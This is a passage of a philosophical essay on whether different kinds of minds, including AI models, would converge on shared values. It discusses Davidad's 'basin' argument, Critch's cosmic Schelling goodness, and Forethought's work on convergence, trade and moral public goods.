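Davidad accepts that human text is responsible and thinks this is a reason for optimism. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a conversation with a researcher who uses the name Vals, he argues that current models are "in the right basin", where a basin is a set of starting points from which reflection leads to the same result. On this view, a model's values can be flawed now, as long as reflection would improve them.

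Davidad concedes to pessimists that a system that learned only by trial and error would almost certainly miss the basin, because specifying a starting point in it might take billions of bits of information. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows that a capable optimiser can lack moral values. But human writing contains the necessary information, and he thinks models learn from it a fairly good account of what is good before their developers train them as assistants. AI systems guided by written principles can then judge and improve one another's behaviour. He still puts the risk of a bad outcome at 5–8%, which he considers unacceptable.

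Davidad also expects independent minds to agree on some values, including compassion and freedom from coercion. He doesn't expect them to agree on "one human, one vote", because it can be hard to say what counts as one individual. He bases the expected agreement on a speculative theory in which minds in many possible universes choose which other minds to simulate. He thinks the largest coalition among them favours certain ways of living, and that these are the ethical ones. Vals replies that theories of this sort have no record of leading people to good decisions. Davidad answers that he believes the theory because it explains many puzzles about existence, not because it has proved useful.

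Vals also raises the objection that human values depend on the path people take to reach them, so even a perfect copy of human values would not determine where reflection should end. Davidad agrees that values depend on the path but expects the different paths to converge eventually. He gives no example of this, and Hubin's two taxpayers, who reflected well and moved further apart, show that we cannot assume it.

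The AlphaZero example also limits what Davidad's evidence can show about minds in general. If models behave well because they have absorbed human writing, their behaviour is weak evidence of how a Martian that had never read any would behave. In that case, Davidad's only support for his claims about such minds is the theory about coalitions.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more by varying what models have in common. They could train equally capable models on texts from societies with very different moralities, and measure their preferences before and after assistant training. If the models' values followed the texts, inheritance from human writing would explain the agreement between models. Systems that learned to cooperate and bargain with one another without any human text would provide a better test, because they would be much closer to independent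 minds. If they came to care about one another's interests even when they gained nothing by it, that would be surprising evidence of convergence.

Testing Davidad's claim about reflection requires a different experiment. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model towards opposed values, let each copy reflect at length without contact with the others, and see whether their preferences converged. To avoid the problems with earlier studies, they would have to allow the copies to express indifference, test them in several contexts, and make them act on some of their choices. Even if the copies agreed, they might only have returned to preferences they learned from their original training text, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models trained on different texts and see whether those models also reached the same preferences.

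## How minds with different preferences can agree on outcomes

Copies of one model might agree on what to do even if they reflected for years and still held opposed values. People often reach such agreements. The buyer of a house wants the house and the seller wants the money, so both want the sale to go through. They usually do not fight, whereas Francis and Charles fought because they wanted the same thing. Wei Dai left compromises like the house sale off his list of metaethical alternatives, but they matter a great deal to how different kinds of mind would get on.

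### Meeting in Paris without a phone

Suppose you and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but you haven't settled where or when and can no longer contact each other. You would probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because you expect your friend to go there and your friend expects the same of you. You don't have to like the tower or think that your friend does. The tower at noon is a focal point, or Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling.

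In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (February 2026), Andrew Critch asks whether minds with no shared history could coordinate on moral judgements as people can on a meeting place. He points out that guessing gets easier when everyone knows that everyone else is guessing too, and easier still when more people join in. Suppose people are trying to meet in Paris, and each independently has a 60% chance of thinking first of the Eiffel Tower and a 40% chance of thinking of Notre-Dame. The tower will be the more popular choice about 75% of the time in a group of 11, and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. With better odds, people who were too unsure to walk across the city become willing to try, which makes the others more confident that somebody will be there.

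Any multiple-choice question, such as whether stealing is good or bad, has what Critch calls a Schelling version. We tell people that everyone in some population is trying to give the same answer to the question, and ask them to give that answer. In his cosmic version, the population includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. Its members cannot communicate, and all they have in common is that their civilisations have succeeded.

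Critch thinks this is enough to settle some questions, because certain norms help civilisations survive and grow at every scale, from individuals within a group, to groups within a society, to civilisations dealing with one another. He expects civilisations with such norms to become larger and so to supply more of the answers. This resembles the argument that evolution favours cooperation, but adds that a mind can lack a norm and still work out that most others would name it.

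### Working out the answer on stealing

Critch defines stealing as violating the resource boundaries of an agent that is capable of coordination, without its permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. To call it bad is only to say that it counts against a plan, so one could still think a particular theft justified. His argument has five steps:

1. It is easy to imagine a civilisation that openly holds that stealing is bad. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it left them. Even the chemical processes in a cell must not interfere with one another too much.
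2. It is hard to imagine a civilisation that openly holds that stealing is good. Its members would have to spend heavily on guarding their supplies, and their long-term plans would keep failing. A society that owned everything in common would not be an example, because its members would still need to know who was going to use what.
3. Intelligent beings who consider the question will notice this difference.
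4. Each of them is trying to match the others and expects them to notice it too, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer, like the Eiffel Tower.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

This conclusion follows largely from the definition, since few people would approve of an act defined as breaking stable expectations. Critch accepts that the early steps are nearly trivial but says they need to be, because very different minds could converge only on an argument that most of them can find. The method is therefore best suited to agreement on basic points. He also thinks that punishing homosexuality is probably cosmically Schelling-bad, but he is less sure how the argument would go, because human ideas about sex and gender depend on the biology and history of our species.

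Simple arguments can also mislead us. Critch imagines that 10% of civilisations call something good for a simple reason, 20% call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% call it good for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We might guess that the answer was "bad", although 80% of the civilisations would call it good.

He uses "Schelling-good" for what a population would call good if its members were trying to match one another's answers, and he insists that this differs from "good". In some communities where he grew up, anyone playing this game would have answered that premarital sex was bad, yet most people were having it. A civilisation could likewise recognise that "stealing is bad" is the cosmic answer without endorsing the norm or obeying it. In Stevenson's terms, this is agreement in belief, so Gibbard's Caligula or a paperclip maximiser could also give the right answer.

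### Objections from Critch's readers

One reader replied that a civilisation that happily robs outsiders could accept the answer but would find the question unnatural. It would rather ask about insiders and outsiders separately, and would expect to hear that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch agrees that one should try different ways of dividing such questions, but he argues that theft between groups damages the larger system they belong to, just as theft between individuals damages a group. This is a good reply where the groups depend on one another, but a civilisation that needs nothing from its neighbours, and has no reason to fear them, loses little by robbing them. The reader added that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales, so conflict between nations may be harder to escape than conflict between individuals.

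Wei Dai doubted that the concept of stealing is general enough. When he uses AI agents to write code, he constantly shuts some down and takes back the resources he gave them. A whole civilisation might work like this, with countless agents serving one superintelligence. Such a civilisation might approve of "stealing" because asking for permission wastes time, or the issue might never arise. Critch answered that if someone interferes with an agent almost continuously, we should perhaps regard the two as one larger agent, whose boundaries nobody has violated. He also said that he chose the word "stealing" to describe taking things across the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, not because humans care about stealing.

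Wei Dai also objected that other civilisations might not be trying to agree on this question. Critch replies that they don't need to be, because he stipulates the shared aim as part of the thought experiment. This protects his argument but limits what we can learn from it about real minds. Wei Dai's civilisation might be able to work out the answer without having much use for it, just as we can work out which heaps of pebbles are correct.

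The answer also depends on who belongs to the population. A Parisian wrote that he had first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, from which France measures its road distances. A Gemini model suggested the Eiffel Tower when he asked it in English and the square when he asked in French. Nobody knows who belongs to a cosmic population, so Critch proposes starting with any broad population, averaging the populations its members would choose, and repeating.

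Another reader feared that this would favour minds that consider only themselves. Suppose half the weight belongs to such minds, and half to open-minded ones that divide their weight equally between the two types. After one round of averaging, the open-minded minds have a quarter of the weight, and after two rounds an eighth. Critch replied that civilisations do better when their members take account of each other, so self-absorbed minds should not do well. That is a reason to give them little weight at the start, but the averaging would still increase that weight.

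A reader suggested that the cosmic answer would permit exploiting powerless beings without limit. Critch speculated that it would not, because any sentient being might become powerless one day and would want a norm that protected it. He is less confident about this than about stealing. Such a norm would appeal most to beings that thought they might need it.

Critch asks people to take cosmic norms into account, but not to replace their own morality with them. His practical reasons are that an agent that follows widely recognised norms will find more partners and avoid the harms of conflict. These reasons would appeal to an agent with almost any final preferences, so such norms could lead very different minds to act alike. But the reasons give the agent only an instrumental preference for following the norms, which it may lose if it no longer needs partners.

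### Why Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that values will converge

A norm against stealing forbids different minds from taking one another's resources, but doesn't settle what they should do with their own. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, addresses that question. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of the value the future could have, and examines how people might still reach one.

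Minds with different preferences could agree on outcomes through widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, come to understand correctly what makes the future good and are strongly motivated to pursue it. They must be motivated to pursue what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would carry on even after learning that something else was better, does not have this motivation.

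Moorhouse and MacAskill think such convergence is unlikely. People now agree about health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters both want to cure diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might consider nearly worthless.

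They compare reflection to a walk. If two people set out from the same place in directions that differ by five degrees, they will be less than a metre apart after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, so the closeness of their values today is weak evidence that their values would stay close after much more reflection. Advice from superintelligent AI could correct people's mistakes of fact and reasoning, but they might use it only to pursue the values they already had.

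The essay also argues that full convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, most people may find the correct view alien, and they may avoid learning it or learn it and not care. If there are no such facts, people have no guarantee of reaching the same view after reflection. Even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of brain produces them most efficiently to converge fully.

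Moorhouse and MacAskill question the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think that shared human preferences are too vague to single out one kind of future. Something about the world, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, would have to lead humans to agree on one, and it would presumably lead other minds to the same conclusion. But their reasoning depends on how exact the agreement has to be. A common psychology could lead people to agree roughly about what makes a human life go well, even if it did not lead them to agree on how to use a galaxy.

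### Trade between people who disagree

Partial convergence would require much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that a minority, possibly as small as one person in a million, comes to hold the correct moral view and wants to act on it. If this minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe, and everyone else wants a pleasant society of a familiar kind, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted without either persuading the other.

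Trade of this kind works best when the parties want different things. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob care above all about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Although Annie and Bob's preferences look more alike, each could probably make a better deal with Claudia than with the other, because no act of worship will satisfy both of them.

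A single use of resources can sometimes satisfy two people with different values. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. But if each person controls one galaxy and values every further galaxy as much as the first, even a perfect combination only gives each the equivalent of two galaxies instead of one.

None of this helps if nobody with power holds the correct view, which is more likely when few people have power. A majority could also ban something that a minority values greatly but the majority does not care about.

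Threats are a more serious danger. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not care about them at all. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. By contrast, both sides expect to gain from an ordinary trade.

If people carry out even a few such threats, the harm could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose 99% of resources go to things worth 1 per unit of resources, and 1% go to carrying out threats that do 100 in harm per unit. The total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per unit, so the harm slightly outweighs the benefit. Figures like these are quite possible on views that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness. Critch expects most civilisations to recognise that threatening others for their resources is bad, but Alice could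 recognise this and still make the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

### A million galaxies and one shared good

Trade can achieve much more if the parties share even a weak preference. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good at 1/1,000.

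Acting alone, everyone chooses the simulations and gets 1. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000.

Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards without having become less selfish. The shared good is a moral public good, meaning something that many people want to exist for moral reasons and that benefits all of them by their own standards, whoever pays for it.

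The result depends on what the million people have in common. The table adds three variations to Forethought's case.

| What people value besides their own simulations | Each person's value if all fund simulations | Each person's value if all fund the other good |
|---|---|---|
| One good that everyone shares | 1 | 1,000 |
| Two goods, each valued by half the people and ignored by the rest | 1 | 500 |
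| Two goods, each valued by half the people and equally disliked by the rest | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

In the two middle rows, each half funds the good it values. In the third row, the two halves' spending cancels out, and everyone would do better to go back to their own simulations. Forethought thinks that most people's values are not directly opposed in this way. In the last row, the parties have no shared value to multiply. A galaxy that serves one person's values is worth nothing to anyone else, and giving one person more means giving another less.

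The number of people also matters. With only 500 owners, the shared good would be worth half as much to each owner as their simulations. In a more detailed example, Forethought divides $100 trillion among ten billion people, who value a dollar spent on their simulations five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. They also have ordinary needs, which matter less as they are met. Acting alone, each person spends $400 on these needs and the rest on simulations. If they coordinate, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars of the shared good, which is worth twice as much to her as a dollar of simulations. They each spend $100 on their needs and together put $99 trillion into the shared good.

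Such an agreement is hard to maintain. If one of the million owners secretly keeps her galaxy while the others contribute theirs, she gets 1 from her own galaxy and 999.999 from the others, for a total of 1,000.999 instead of 1,000. Everyone has the same temptation, and if they all give in, each gets only 1. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, and a contract that requires only 90% to sign tempts each person to leave it to the others. People might even alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore prefers to spread power widely and let governments tax people for goods that they vote for.

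The essay also considers cooperation with distant minds we can never contact. If their reasoning resembles ours, our decision to fund a shared good is evidence that they will fund it too. This removes the temptation to leave the work to them, because deciding to do so would be evidence that they had decided the same. But what they fund matters to us only if we value it too, so this form of cooperation also requires different kinds of mind to share a final preference, even if only a weak one.

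In its figures, Forethought assumes that people keep valuing each additional galaxy as much as the last. Some people may instead spend a fixed share of their wealth on moral causes regardless of how much good it does, as many donors seem to do now. Coordination would not lead these people to give more.

### Telling a bargain from a shared preference

A million people could all fund flourishing civilisations while caring more about other things. An observer could test for this by changing the balance of power or the terms of the agreement and seeing whether the agreement survived. Suppose one owner gained control of all the galaxies. The flourishing civilisations would then be worth 1,000 to her and her own simulations 1,000,000, so she would switch to the simulations. She did share a preference with the others, but it was weak, and the agreement depended on how power was divided.

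The philosopher John Rawls drew a similar distinction in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*. He called an agreement that rests only on personal or group interests a mere modus vivendi, "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". He hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies could instead each endorse the same principles of justice on moral grounds. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* explains that support for such a consensus is supposed to stay the same even when the balance of power shifts, but argues that Rawls's version could not be that stable.

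To apply the test to Francis and Charles, suppose that Milan yields 100 units of revenue, that a war would cost each of them 20, and that each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer to divide the revenue equally and take 50. If Francis grows stronger and his chance of winning rises to 80%, war is worth 80 − 20 = 60 to him, and he will demand better terms. If he still accepts 50, he probably has another reason, such as thinking an equal division fair.

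We would learn much less from a smaller change. If Francis's chance rose only to 65%, war would be worth 45 to him, and he would keep to the equal division out of self-interest alone. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* makes a related point against Rawls, using formal models of democracy to argue that self-interested citizens can keep an agreement stable. An agreement's survival is therefore evidence of a shared preference only if the change was large enough to give one party a selfish reason to break it. If the agreement collapses, the parties may still have shared a preference that was too weak to outweigh one party's gain. For example, Francis might value fairness at 5 units and still give it up for a gain of 10.

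A bargain can also become a shared preference. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that the Mormon Church defended polygamy for much of the nineteenth century, until the United States government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. They would probably still disapprove if the government stopped objecting tomorrow, whereas Mormons in 1890 might have gone back to it.
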